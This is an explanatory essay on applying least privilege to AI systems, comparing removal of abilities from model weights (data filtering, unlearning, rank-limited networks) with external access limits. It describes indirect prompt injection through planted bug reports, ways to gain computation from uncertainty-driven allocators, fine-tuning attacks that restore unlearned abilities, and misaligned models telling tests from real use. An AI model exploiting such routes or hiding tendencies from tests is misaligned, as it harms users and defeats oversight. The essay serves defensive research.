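# Least privilege for AI systems: removing abilities from model weights compared with granting narrow external capabilities

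## Least privilege and the two places where it can be applied

Least privilege is the computer security rule that a program or user should have only the access the current job requires. Engineers have applied it to ordinary software for half a century, limiting access to things such as files, network connections and the ability to start other programs. An AI model also has a large stock of knowledge and skills, and hardly any single job needs all of them. Developers can try to remove the abilities a job doesn't need from the model itself, or they can leave the model unchanged and limit what it can access.

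The standard wording of the rule comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder on controlling access to stored data. They wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that a narrow grant limits the damage from an accident or an error. It also reduces the ways privileged programs can interact, which makes unintended or improper uses of a privilege rarer, and it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. They gave the military's "need-to-know" rule as an example.

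They did not name deliberate attack among those reasons, but they clearly had it in mind, since they warned elsewhere in the paper that an intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system. In *Paradigm Regained* (2003), Miller and Shapiro illustrated the risk of attack with the card game Solitaire. The game needs to draw in its own window, receive the player's input and perhaps save to one file. On the common operating systems of the time, it ran with all of its user's permissions, so it could search the user's email and sell what it found without breaking any rule of the system. Anyone who takes over such a program gets the same access.

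Least privilege was one of eight design principles in the 1975 paper, and two of the others are closely related to it. Under "fail-safe defaults", a system refuses access unless someone has given a reason to allow it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for this default because a faulty mechanism for granting access tends to refuse legitimate requests, which people soon notice, while a faulty mechanism for forbidding access tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. "Complete mediation" means that the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

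### Models, agents and planted text

Most current AI models are neural networks, layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The weights are numbers that set the strength of those connections, and they strongly affect what the model produces from a given input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that training repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples. Pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, uses billions or trillions of examples and gives the model its broad knowledge. Fine-tuning is training on further data to adapt the model to a task or make it more useful or safer. Because the resulting skills aren't written by hand, developers can't remove one by deleting a line of code.

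The weights usually stay fixed while people use the finished model, but the context changes. The context is everything the model is given as input at that moment: the user's prompt, any standing instructions from the developer (the system prompt), and any documents or earlier messages that the surrounding software has added.

An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs commands, and with enough independence to pursue a goal over many steps. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write a single step like this:

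a_t ~ f(· | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t)

Here f is the language model, p is the user's prompt, Tr_{t−1} is the record of every earlier action and its result, and M_t is memory that persists from one task to the next. The model uses these to generate the next action, a_t, which may be a message to the user or a call to a tool. Software outside the model carries out the call and adds the result to the record, and the cycle starts again. The paper's example is a cooking assistant that searches for recipes, asks the user to choose one, checks the pantry and orders the missing ingredients. The user's messages end up in the same context as text from recipe blogs, which anybody could have written.

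Mixing instructions with data is a security problem. Developers have tried marking which text is data and training models to give instructions priority over it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes such measures as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that does not inherently make it.

Attackers exploit this through jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards and obtain harmful output, such as instructions for a weapon. Prompt injection concerns who has the authority to instruct an agent. In the direct form, as Siu and colleagues define it, an authorised user gives an instruction that conflicts with one of higher authority, such as the system prompt. In the indirect form, an attacker plants text in a web page, email or document that the agent later reads. The agent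 follows the text and acts against the user's task, even though the source has no authority to instruct it.

The wording of a request often does not show whether it is harmless or harmful. Siu and colleagues give the example of an instruction to delete a file, which is routine if the user wants the file deleted but sabotage if a stranger inserted the instruction. A filter that checks only the wording has to block the instruction in both cases or allow it in both.

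### Capability, permission and authority

The literature on AI security uses "capability" with two different meanings. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks or functions that a person or system can perform, and how competently, under specific conditions. In computer security, a capability is something a program holds, which Saltzer and Schroeder defined as "an unforgeable ticket" proving that whoever presents it may access the object named on it. "Ability" is a clearer word for the AI researchers' meaning, and "capability token" (or "object capability") for the security engineers'.

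A program's abilities are separate from its permissions. A model may be able to draft a flawless payment order but hold no token for any bank account, while a ten-line script with almost no skill holds the token. A proposal to "remove a capability" from an agent might mean retraining a neural network, which costs money and has an uncertain result, or it might mean deleting one entry from a table of permissions.

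A second distinction is between permission, which is what a component may do directly, and authority, which is every effect it can bring about, including through others. Miller and Shapiro illustrate this with two programs, Alice and Bob, and a system file. Alice has permission to read the file and to talk to Bob, but Bob has no permission to read the file. He still has authority to read it, because Alice can send him copies of the text without either of them breaking a rule.

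An analyst can read permissions off the system's current arrangement. Authority is harder to establish because it also depends on how everything along the path behaves. Bob's authority exists only because Alice passes things on. An analyst who looks only at who is connected to whom can rule out authority when there is no path, but can otherwise conclude only that it is possible. Treating every program as hostile in this way is safe, but Miller and Shapiro objected that it leaves out programs written to restrain others, such as an Alice who would pass on only a summary. Miller and others later worked on defining permission and authority precisely, and *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposed formal definitions.

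Miller and Shapiro thought it unclear whether "least privilege" in the 1975 rule meant least permission or least authority. They argued that authority is what matters, both for getting work done and for limiting harm. Authority is harder to work out when an AI model is in Alice's position. An engineer can read an ordinary program's code to find out what it will pass on, but the inner workings of models, as Bengio and colleagues put it, remain poorly understood.

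### Inside the model and outside it

Weight-level scoping limits what a model can do by changing what its weights contain or which of them run. Developers can filter the training data so that the model never learns certain material, as in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They can also restrict the model's internal computation for one request and restore it for the next, as *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) proposes. Companies generally serve every user from the same weights and rely on refusal training and output filters as safeguards. Rauba and colleagues object that these safeguards leave the relevant computation encoded in the weights, where some prompt, or enough repeated attempts, may trigger it. If an ability is really absent, no user can trigger it, however the prompt is worded.

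External restriction leaves the weights unchanged and controls the model's tools, data and channels. Its strictest form comes from object-capability systems, in which a program can affect only the things it holds a capability token for. The original purpose, described in Miller's dissertation *Robust Composition* (2006), was to let separately written programs cooperate, some of them possibly malicious, while keeping the hazards of interference small.

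How little access a program needs for a job depends partly on how it receives that access. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" gives cp the names of two files. Used this way, cp has to open the files itself, so it must be able to open any file its user might name, and even the least privilege it can work with is nearly all of its user's authority. In "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the user's command shell opens the two files and passes only those to cat. On ordinary systems cat still runs with all of its user's authority, but it needs only the two open files, so a stricter system could take the rest away without breaking the command.

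Government advice on agents tends to favour external limits on the model. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports the NCSC's view that designers should constrain a model's actions with deterministic safeguards, which behave the same way every time, rather than only trying to keep malicious text away from it. The NCSC also wants least privilege for language models, so that no model has more privileges than the parties who interact with it. In May 2026, the American cyber-security agency CISA and five partner agencies issued guidance on agents (CISA, 2026). CISA's notice listed privilege escalation, in which a program or attacker gains more access than anyone intended, among the new risks.

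### An agent that maintains a library

To compare the two approaches, suppose the maintainers of an open-source library hand much of the daily work to an AI agent. The library is freely available code that other programmers build into their own software. The agent reads bug reports, which anyone on the internet can file. It edits the source code, runs the tests and posts review comments that anyone can read.

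To do this well, it has to find flaws, including security flaws. It does not need to build exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw. It also does not need to publish releases (the finished versions that users install) or read the signing keys (the secret numbers the project uses to prove that a release is genuine).

Of the exclusions on that list, building an exploit is an ability, while publishing a release and reading a key are matters of access. An agent that can build an exploit can write it anywhere it can write text, including in a public comment. Skill alone will not let the agent publish a release or read a key if the system around it is sound. Weight-level scoping therefore looks like the natural tool for exploits, and external restriction for releases and keys.

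Both halves of that division have complications. Finding a flaw takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting one, so removing that knowledge from the weights could also remove a valuable ability. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. On the access side, suppose that the maintainers deny the agent permission to publish but let it edit the main copy of the source, and a separate release program builds and signs whatever code is there each night. The agent can then control what users install without having permission to publish or ever seeing a key.

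Something close to this happened to Cline, an open-source coding tool. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher adnanthekhan, describes how the project let an agent with broad privileges read strangers' bug reports between December 2025 and February 2026, which exposed the credentials used to publish its releases.

### Where the harm can come from

Harm can come from different sources, and a limit that stops one may do nothing about another. The most familiar source is a user with bad aims, such as a contributor to the library who is entitled to give the agent work and asks it to turn a known flaw into an attack. Such a user may try a jailbreak. Bengio and colleagues note that users can still sometimes obtain harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

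A third party without an account with the agent can plant text simply by filing a bug report. In Siu and colleagues' threat model, this attacker acts only through what the agent reads and needs no access to the underlying model. The planted text can also stay in the agent's memory and affect later tasks, long after the maintainers have closed the report.

Someone who obtains the weights, whether by downloading a published copy or stealing one, can run the model on other machines without the project's tools or checks. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall open-weight models after release and that these models' safeguards are easier to remove. The library's signing keys are as safe as before, but the new holder can use whatever skill the model has at building exploits.

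A policy can be mistaken without anyone intending harm. The maintainers may give the agent a key it doesn't need because that was the quickest way to get a test running, or the model's developer may leave an ability off the list of those to remove. Saltzer and Schroeder had this kind of accident or error in mind, and their point about defaults applies here. If something is left off a list of things to forbid, it stays allowed, and probably nobody notices.

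The remaining source is misalignment, a model's tendency to use its abilities in ways that conflict with what people intend. A misaligned model may do this even when the text in its context is harmless and the user is honest. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so testing may not settle whether a model has this tendency. A misaligned agent working on the library would also start with more access than any outsider, since the maintainers have already given it the right to edit the code.

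## What privilege can mean inside a model

An ordinary computer can keep its permissions in a table, and an administrator can delete any one of them. A neural network has no such table, so researchers applying least privilege inside a model have to limit something else. Some limit which abilities the model keeps or which requests it answers. Others limit how much of the network's computation a request can use or what an outsider could infer from the network's internal data.

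### Deny-lists and allow-lists of abilities

In active scoping, developers list the abilities a model should lack and try to remove only those, for instance by unlearning (further training meant to erase particular knowledge). In passive scoping, they list the abilities the model should keep and try to get rid of the rest. They might filter the training data down to approved material, or compress a finished model so that it stays good only at the approved tasks.

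Hernandez (2025), in a master's thesis at MIT, presents passive scoping as the AI counterpart of least privilege. Developers specify which abilities a system should keep, "restricting all others by default". Most safeguards instead restrict known dangers, so they don't cover attacks or unwanted abilities that developers fail to anticipate. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues, including Hernandez, make the same argument based on fail-safe defaults in information security.

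Only passive scoping denies by default. Suppose the developer of the library agent's model lists only exploit-building for removal and doesn't think of impersonation, the skill of writing a message that sounds so much like a trusted maintainer that a colleague approves a bad change. Active scoping leaves this skill in place because it isn't on the list. A passive list instead names the abilities to keep, which might be understanding bug reports, editing code, running tests and writing review comments. Impersonation isn't on that list either, so it should be removed. Passive scoping also makes mistakes easier to notice, as Saltzer and Schroeder argued about access to files. If the developer forgets to list bug reports in French, the maintainers will find out when one arrives.

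Abilities are harder to separate than files, though. Writing a tactful review comment takes most of the skills that impersonation takes, and the agent sees the maintainers' own messages as it works. If a developer keeps all those skills, the model may still be able to impersonate a maintainer, even though that ability isn't on the list. Passive scoping therefore specifies default-deny, but whether any method achieves it has to be tested. Hernandez tried filters built from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a large set of separate features. The filters made models safer than prompting or a low-compute form of fine-tuning did, but left room for improvement.

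### Teaching a model to refuse everything off-topic

A cheaper substitute is to leave the abilities where they are and teach the model to turn down any request outside its job. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared several ways of doing this. They define a scoped model as a function f over the set Q of all possible requests:

f(q) ∈ R if q ∈ D_rel

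f(q) = ⊥ if q ∈ D_irr, where D_irr = Q \ D_rel

Here D_rel is the set of relevant requests, R is the set of ordinary answers and ⊥ stands for a rejection. D_irr is every other request, so the definition is an allow-list. The training data can't be an allow-list, because someone has to choose particular off-topic requests for the model to practise refusing. Yunis and colleagues typically used 2,048 permitted requests and 2,048 off-topic ones, then measured refusals both on topics in the training set and on topics missing from it, which stand in for abilities nobody thought to list.

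The simplest method was a system prompt telling the model to answer only on the permitted topics, which the researchers kept when they tried the other methods. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to answer permitted requests normally and to reply "I cannot answer that." to the rest. Direct preference optimisation trained it on pairs of responses, with the right one ranked above the wrong one. The probe was a small classifier that read the model's activations, the numbers passing through the network as it processes a text, and blocked off-topic requests before the model replied. Circuit Breakers, originally designed to block dangerous requests, pushed the activations for an off-topic request perpendicular to their original direction, so that the model could not write a coherent reply.

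The table gives average results for Mistral-7B, an open-weight model. The permitted topics were six kinds of classification and writing task, and the refusals in training covered only mathematics and working out the results of described functions. Other topics, such as biology questions and lunch recipes, were in neither group.

| Method | Listed off-topic requests refused | Unlisted off-topic requests refused | Permitted requests wrongly refused |
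|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 70% | 42% | 10% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 95% | 28% | 1% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 100% | 54% | 1% |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 100% | 54% | 7% |
| Circuit Breakers | 100% | 79% | 10% |
| Probe | 100% | 91% | 19% |

Fine-tuning produced nearly perfect refusals on the topics in the training set but let through most of the others, so the researchers' allow-list in effect became a deny-list. The probe came closest to default-deny, but it also refused almost a fifth of legitimate requests. When the researchers swapped the two sets, so that the refusals in training covered six kinds of task, fine-tuning refused 52% of unlisted requests and Circuit Breakers refused 96%. Their other tests also showed that fine-tuning improves as the refused examples become more varied. Delcourt and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much smaller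 test on two Llama 3.2 models, which they tried to confine to science and engineering questions. Prompting was fragile, while classifiers applied to the activations distinguished these questions from others more than 90% of the time at the best layers.

A longer version of the Mistral study, *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024), compares activations before and after training. Fine-tuning and preference optimisation changed them only near the end of the context, whereas Circuit Breakers changed them throughout. The researchers suggest that this is why Circuit Breakers held up better against adversarial prompts. This is plausible, but the changes were much weaker on unlisted topics, and small differences in the number of training steps could greatly alter Circuit Breakers' results.

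All of this is suppression, because the weights still hold the ability to write the refused answer. The objection about repeated attempts therefore applies. Rauba and colleagues give the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the probability that a single attempt produces the forbidden output. If p is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts is about 63%.

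### Privilege as reachable computation

In a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Rauba and colleagues propose limiting the computation itself. They define privilege as the set of internal computations that a model can reach during a forward pass, which is one run of the network from the input text to a prediction of what comes next. An operator T_g turns the full weights θ into restricted weights θ(g) = T_g(θ), where g is the privilege setting. The highest setting restores the original model, and raising g must never shrink the set of reachable computations.

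Their design has three parts. A monitor extracts signals s(x) from a request x, such as signs of risk. An allocator turns the signals into a setting, g(x) = φ(s(x)), and an enforcer applies that setting inside the forward pass. The allocator should solve this problem:

minimise E[g(x)] subject to E[r(x, y)] ≥ u₀

The score r(x, y) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the output y does the task in request x. E is the average over requests and outputs, and u₀ is the lowest average score the operator will accept. The formula captures "no more than the job needs" quite well for a whole service, but it guarantees nothing about a single request. If 99 requests run at setting 128 and one runs at 2,048, the average setting is about 147, and the request at 2,048 may be the dangerous one. The objective doesn't include harm unless the operator builds it into the score.

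The enforcer in their experiments is a Nested Least-Privilege Network. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying lists of numbers by matrices of weights. Rauba and colleagues replace such a matrix W with a product BA, which is a sum of simple pieces, and keep only the first g of them:

W(g) = B₍:,1₎A₍1,:₎ + B₍:,2₎A₍2,:₎ + … + B₍:,g₎A₍g,:₎

Each piece is one column of B multiplied by one row of A. Mathematicians call it a rank-one term, because all its outputs lie along a single direction. A two-by-two matrix is enough to show what happens:

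```
W(2) = | 3  1 |  =  | 2  2 |  +  |  1  -1 |
       | 1  3 |     | 2  2 |     | -1   1 |
```

The piece with the 2s is the column (2, 2) times the row (1, 1). The other piece is the column (1, −1) times the row (1, −1). At g = 2, the input (1, 0) gives (3, 1) and the input (0, 1) gives (1, 3), so later layers receive different values for the two inputs. At g = 1, only the piece with the 2s is left, and both inputs give (2, 2). The layer's output now depends only on the sum of the two input numbers, and the difference between them is lost. No rewording of the prompt can get that difference through this layer, because its two output numbers are always equal. At g = 0, the output is always zero.

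The example also shows that a low setting can introduce new errors, not just remove answers. The input (1, 0) used to give (3, 1) and now gives something else. Rauba and colleagues say only that they "generally expect" performance to fall as g falls. They also note that computation may be spread over many layers, so cutting one layer may not entirely remove an ability from the network.

Cutting down an ordinary trained matrix in this way ruins the model well before the rank gets low. Rauba and colleagues therefore fine-tune the pieces first. At each training step, they run the model at full rank and at one randomly chosen lower rank, then adjust the weights to improve performance at both.

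### What the experiments found

The experiments tested allocators on small open models, using puzzles of adjustable difficulty, such as deciding whether every bracket in a string has a match. One allocator used the lowest rank that met an accuracy target on practice data. Another started at the lowest rank and raised it step by step whenever the model's answer was uncertain, with uncertainty measured as one minus the probability of the most likely answer. A variant jumped to full rank the first time the answer was uncertain. The table shows accuracy, with the average rank in brackets, averaged over targets of 80%, 90% and 95%.

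| Model and puzzle | Full rank | Lowest rank | One fixed rank | Step by step | Jump to full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, matching brackets | 99% (2,048) | 87% (128) | 91% (469) | 90% (240) | 90% (315) |
| Pythia-1B, finding a substring | 100% (2,048) | 76% (128) | 92% (597) | 89% (291) | 90% (859) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, comparing lengths | 99% (896) | 71% (56) | 92% (485) | 90% (223) | 90% (385) |
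| Qwen2.5-0.5B, finding a substring | 100% (896) | 78% (56) | 93% (299) | 90% (178) | 90% (353) |

Raising the rank step by step roughly halved the average rank compared with a fixed setting, but lowered accuracy by one to three points. It is also slower, because the model has to run again after every increase. Selective allocation is worthwhile because, at low rank, the model kept most of its accuracy on easy puzzles but did worse on hard ones.

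Another experiment tested whether low rank removes an ability or only hides it. The researchers told Pythia-1B to ignore the bracket puzzle and write a poem about the moon. At rank 512 and above, the accuracy of its answers fell to roughly chance, but a simple classifier could still read the correct solution from the last layer's activations. At rank 64 and below, the classifier failed too. This is good evidence that the model no longer computed the solution in a form the classifier could read, though a more powerful classifier, or one attached to an earlier layer, might have detected it.

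Rauba and colleagues ran a test closer to real knowledge, using school and university subjects. They fitted the nested layers to Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned it on about a billion tokens (word fragments) of general text and cut the rank of single blocks. Most cuts had a negligible effect, but a few hurt particular subjects. They then searched for combinations of up to nine cuts. Each combination's score was its accuracy on the subjects to keep minus twice its accuracy on the subjects to suppress, with a heavy penalty if any kept subject lost more than one percentage point. Some combinations lowered accuracy in chemistry alone, or in biology and chemistry together, with little damage to the other subjects.

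This is active scoping. The search can suppress chemistry only if someone names it first, and the result for a subject on neither list is unpredictable.

### Whether rank measures danger

Running every request at the lowest rank until there is reason to raise it denies computation by default. This does not supply the default-deny rule that active scoping lacks, because the amount of computation is a poor guide to what a model can do. Llama-3.2-1B, another model in the same tests, kept at least 96% accuracy on all three puzzles with a sixteenth of its full rank. By the objective's measure, it had lost 94% of its privilege but almost none of the abilities under test. Rauba and colleagues agree that no rank need correspond to any particular ability, and they call average rank a proxy. A short recipe for a poison might need much less of the network than a long, harmless proof. Developers who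 want a switch for one kind of knowledge can build it in during pre-training, as AE Studio's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) does with separate modules.

The paper makes two statements about recovery that are hard to reconcile. An appendix says that repeated querying cannot bring back a suppressed ability unless the system grants more privilege, but the impact statement says that such abilities "may be recoverable under adaptive prompting or downstream fine-tuning". The stronger claim holds for any output that the restricted network cannot produce, such as two unequal numbers from the small matrix at g = 1. Nobody has shown that an ability like exploit-building falls into that class at a given rank, and an unusual prompt may still elicit it through the computation that remains. Because the method is meant to be reversible, the weights also still contain all of B and A,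 so anyone who obtains the weights can set g back to its maximum.

The allocator is another weak point. Its only input in the experiments was the prompt, although in principle it could also use the user's role or other information from outside the conversation. The escalating policies raised the rank whenever the model was uncertain. This makes sense for puzzles, where uncertainty usually means that the problem is hard, but in a hostile setting it lets whoever writes the prompt control the privilege level. A contributor who wants an exploit can pose a difficult, ambiguous problem and get the extra computation. For the library agent, the attacker need not even be a user, because the allocator also reads bug reports from strangers.

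One repair is to set a ceiling based on facts that the prompt cannot alter, such as who has logged in, and let the prompt change the setting only below it. Rauba and colleagues mention such ceilings but did not test them. A ceiling would also do little about the bug report, because the agent reads it while working for a maintainer entitled to a high setting.

### A theorem about learning only what the task needs

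Rauba and colleagues promise custom access only "insofar as fundamental limits permit", and they cite a theorem for those limits. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) studied the case where people don't want to send raw data, such as a photograph, to an online service. Instead, the person's device computes a representation Z from the photograph X and sends only Z. The service uses Z to predict a label Y, such as whether the face is smiling. Ideally, Z would be useful for predicting Y and reveal nothing else.

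"Nothing else" can't be taken literally, because the label itself gives things away. In the face dataset that Stadler and colleagues used, the label "attractive" correlates with perceived gender, so a service that learns one learns something about the other. They call this unavoidable part the fundamental leakage. Their version of least privilege forbids only what goes beyond it. A representation satisfies the principle at level γ if, for every attribute S of the data,

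Pr[guess S correctly from Z and Y] / Pr[guess S correctly from Y alone] ≤ 2^γ

Usefulness is similarly the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the accuracy of predicting Y from Z to the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. The theorem assumes that the data have finitely many possible values and that every label has some chance of being right for every input, P(Y = y | X = x) > 0, as happens when labels are noisy or subjective. Under these conditions, no representation can satisfy the principle at level γ and have usefulness greater than γ.

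Suppose a service predicts smiles with an accuracy of 0.8, while always guessing the more common label gives an accuracy of 0.5. The gain is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, or about 0.68 on the logarithmic scale. The representation must then violate the principle at every level below 0.68, so the worst-leaking attribute leaks by a factor of at least 1.6.

That attribute can be quite contrived. Suppose half the photographs show a smile, the labels are right 80% of the time, and Z records whether the photograph actually shows a smile. We sort the photographs under each label into five albums of equal size, four for the correctly labelled photographs and one for the mislabelled ones. Someone who knows only the label guesses the right album 20% of the time. Someone who also knows Z can tell whether the label is right, and so guesses the album correctly one time in four for correctly labelled photographs and every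 time for mislabelled ones, for a total of 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 40%. Knowing Z doubles the success rate, which is a larger leak than the theorem requires, but nobody would mind it.

Features learned for one task can also reveal sensitive information. Stadler and colleagues trained networks on roughly 8,400 face photographs from a dataset of about 13,000, using each of 12 attributes in turn as the task. For every task, the learned features helped an adversary infer at least one other attribute more than they helped with the task itself. Features learned for predicting smiles, for example, helped an adversary infer whether the person was white. When the researchers trained the network to hide the attribute that leaked most, that leak shrank, but the features still helped an adversary infer a different attribute more than they helped with the task. The researchers call this effect "whack-a-mole".

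The theorem doesn't establish that a model with one useful ability must also have some unwanted ones. Its adversary wants to learn about private data and sees only the representation. A person asking a chatbot to build an exploit typed the input and wants knowledge or skill that the input lacks. The theorem also measures what an ideal guesser could infer about X with unlimited computation, whereas an ability depends on computations the model can actually carry out. Finally, the theorem guarantees that some attribute leaks but doesn't identify which one. Stadler and colleagues found that hiding one chosen attribute is sometimes possible, so even a close analogue of the theorem for abilities would not rule out removing exploit-building in particular.

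The assumption about labels matters too. If the input fully determines the label, a representation can satisfy the principle perfectly by containing only the label. The input usually determines whether a piece of code passes a fixed set of tests, but it doesn't determine whether a review comment is helpful. The right answer to most requests people make of language models is at least partly a matter of judgement. An analogue of the theorem would therefore count mainly against the strictest reading of passive scoping, in which a model useful for reviewing code must be useless for everything else.

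## Keeping abilities out of the weights, and whether they stay out

Anyone with a copy of the weights can turn a low rank back up, so developers who want an ability to be absent have to change what the weights contain. They can leave a subject out of the training data, or train a finished model to lose what it learned about the subject. A newer approach steers what the model learns about the subject into one part of the network, which the developers can then delete. All three are forms of active scoping.

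A model that fails questions on a subject may only be suppressing the answers, so researchers also fine-tune it on text about the subject and measure how much text or computing it needs to match a comparable unrestricted model. If it needs very little, the knowledge was probably still in the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most increase the amount of data and computing required.

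### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tried to train language models that know little about the biology relevant to weapons. They measured this with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that specialists wrote as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The test comes with 24,453 related documents, and the researchers used a language model to list key terms from them.

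Their filter looked for those terms in every training document. About 92% of the documents in the main stage of training contained fewer than two and passed immediately. The rest could go to a classifier, trained on about 198,000 examples to identify a text's actual subject. It would clear, for instance, advice to cover your cough so that pathogens don't spread. Running the classifier took about 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

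The researchers compared two versions of the filter. The strong filter dropped every document the word list caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the main training documents and 9.36% of a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end. The weak filter did the same in the main stage but used the classifier on the final set, where it dropped 4.96%. With each version, they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a network, mostly weights) from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

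The filtered models did about as well as random guessing when they had to complete an answer without seeing the options. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model, though Circuit Breakers lowered scores further. The researchers saw no loss in general knowledge or reading.

The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on related scientific text better than any of the alternatives, in attacks of up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. That was more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Another test used ordinary Wikipedia text for fine-tuning, as an innocent user adapting the model might. Circuit Breakers soon stopped working, but the filtered models did no better on the filtered topics than before, as one would expect if they had no hidden abilities to restore.

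O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't very much, since anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing for one such attack costs about $50, and that reversing the safeguard costs under $100 if a suitable dataset is at hand. On these figures, the safeguard protects almost entirely because the text and the people who know how to use it are scarce.

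Maiwald and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, using data that excluded proteins from viruses. These models did worse than unfiltered ones on viral proteins and about as well on others, and the gap on viral proteins grew with model size. But the excluded sequences are available in a public database, and fine-tuning on them restored nearly all the lost performance, at a cost of about $80 even for the largest model.

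### Information that arrives in the context

A filtered model can still use information missing from its training data if that information is in its context. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that experts could answer from memory and that anyone could answer after reading a particular paper's abstract. The filtered models did poorly without the abstracts, but with the abstracts in the context they did well, much like the unfiltered model. Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model made it fail even when the abstract was supplied. None of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

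This matters a great deal for agents, because they spend much of their time reading. Suppose a developer filters exploit techniques out of the training data for the library agent's model. The agent can still read about a technique in a stranger's bug report or on the web, and the model may then be able to apply it. The filter limits only what the model knows at the start of a task. To limit what it learns during the task, someone has to control the agent's tools and sources. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences available but advises developers not to rely on it alone.

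Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no particular knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request. Casper and colleagues conclude that filters have worked for whole fields of science and engineering but not for toxicity or some niche scientific topics. They also describe the filtering for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models as ineffective. A misaligned agent's willingness to misuse its access is a tendency, so there is little reason to expect a filter to remove it.

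### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering out whole documents can discard a mostly harmless article because of one dangerous paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used a classifier to mark tokens that belonged to the unwanted subject, replaced them with a placeholder, and did not train the model to predict them. They chose medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's ability in biology, a neighbouring subject.

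They measured the effect as a slowdown, which is the filtered model's training computation divided by the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 when they removed documents and more than 7,000 when they removed tokens. Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew. Token filtering slightly reduced biology scores and had no visible effect on more distant subjects.

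Rathi and Radford found that models made ignorant of medicine by token removal could still recognise medical questions well enough to refuse them. After refusal training, these models declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

### Unlearning after training

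Filtering requires a new training run, so it can't remove abilities from a model that already exists. Unlearning takes much less compute because it starts from the finished model. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) describes the aim as making a system forget whatever a given set of examples demonstrates, without affecting unrelated tasks.

The simplest method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights so that the model predicts the unwanted text worse. Researchers most often compare new methods with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which pushes the model's activations for unwanted text towards a random direction while keeping its activations for other text close to their original values.

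Early results were poor. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that Deeb and Roger found recovery rates above 88% in 2024. It also describes a test in which researchers make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on some of them and then ask about the others. If a model unlearns 100 unrelated facts and retraining on 50 of them brings back the other 50, those 50 must have been in the weights all along, because the retraining text didn't contain them.

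*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that fine-tuning an RMU model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous abilities. A different attack, which left the weights unchanged, brought accuracy on WMDP's biology questions back to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Ten unrelated examples could not have taught the model this knowledge, so RMU had suppressed it without removing it.

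Results from 2026 are not much better. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and found that current defences added after pre-training were largely unsuccessful. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a modest amount of retraining restored 27 percentage points of accuracy to a Llama-3.1-8B model treated with RMU, and 30 points to one treated with a newer variant. Some other versions recovered little, but only because unlearning had damaged them generally, so low recovery is a good result only if the model still works.

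Some defences are designed specifically to resist fine-tuning, but attackers can use other methods. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that two attacks involving no fine-tuning succeeded 16–97% of the time on models with such defences. Without those attacks, the success rate was below 10%.

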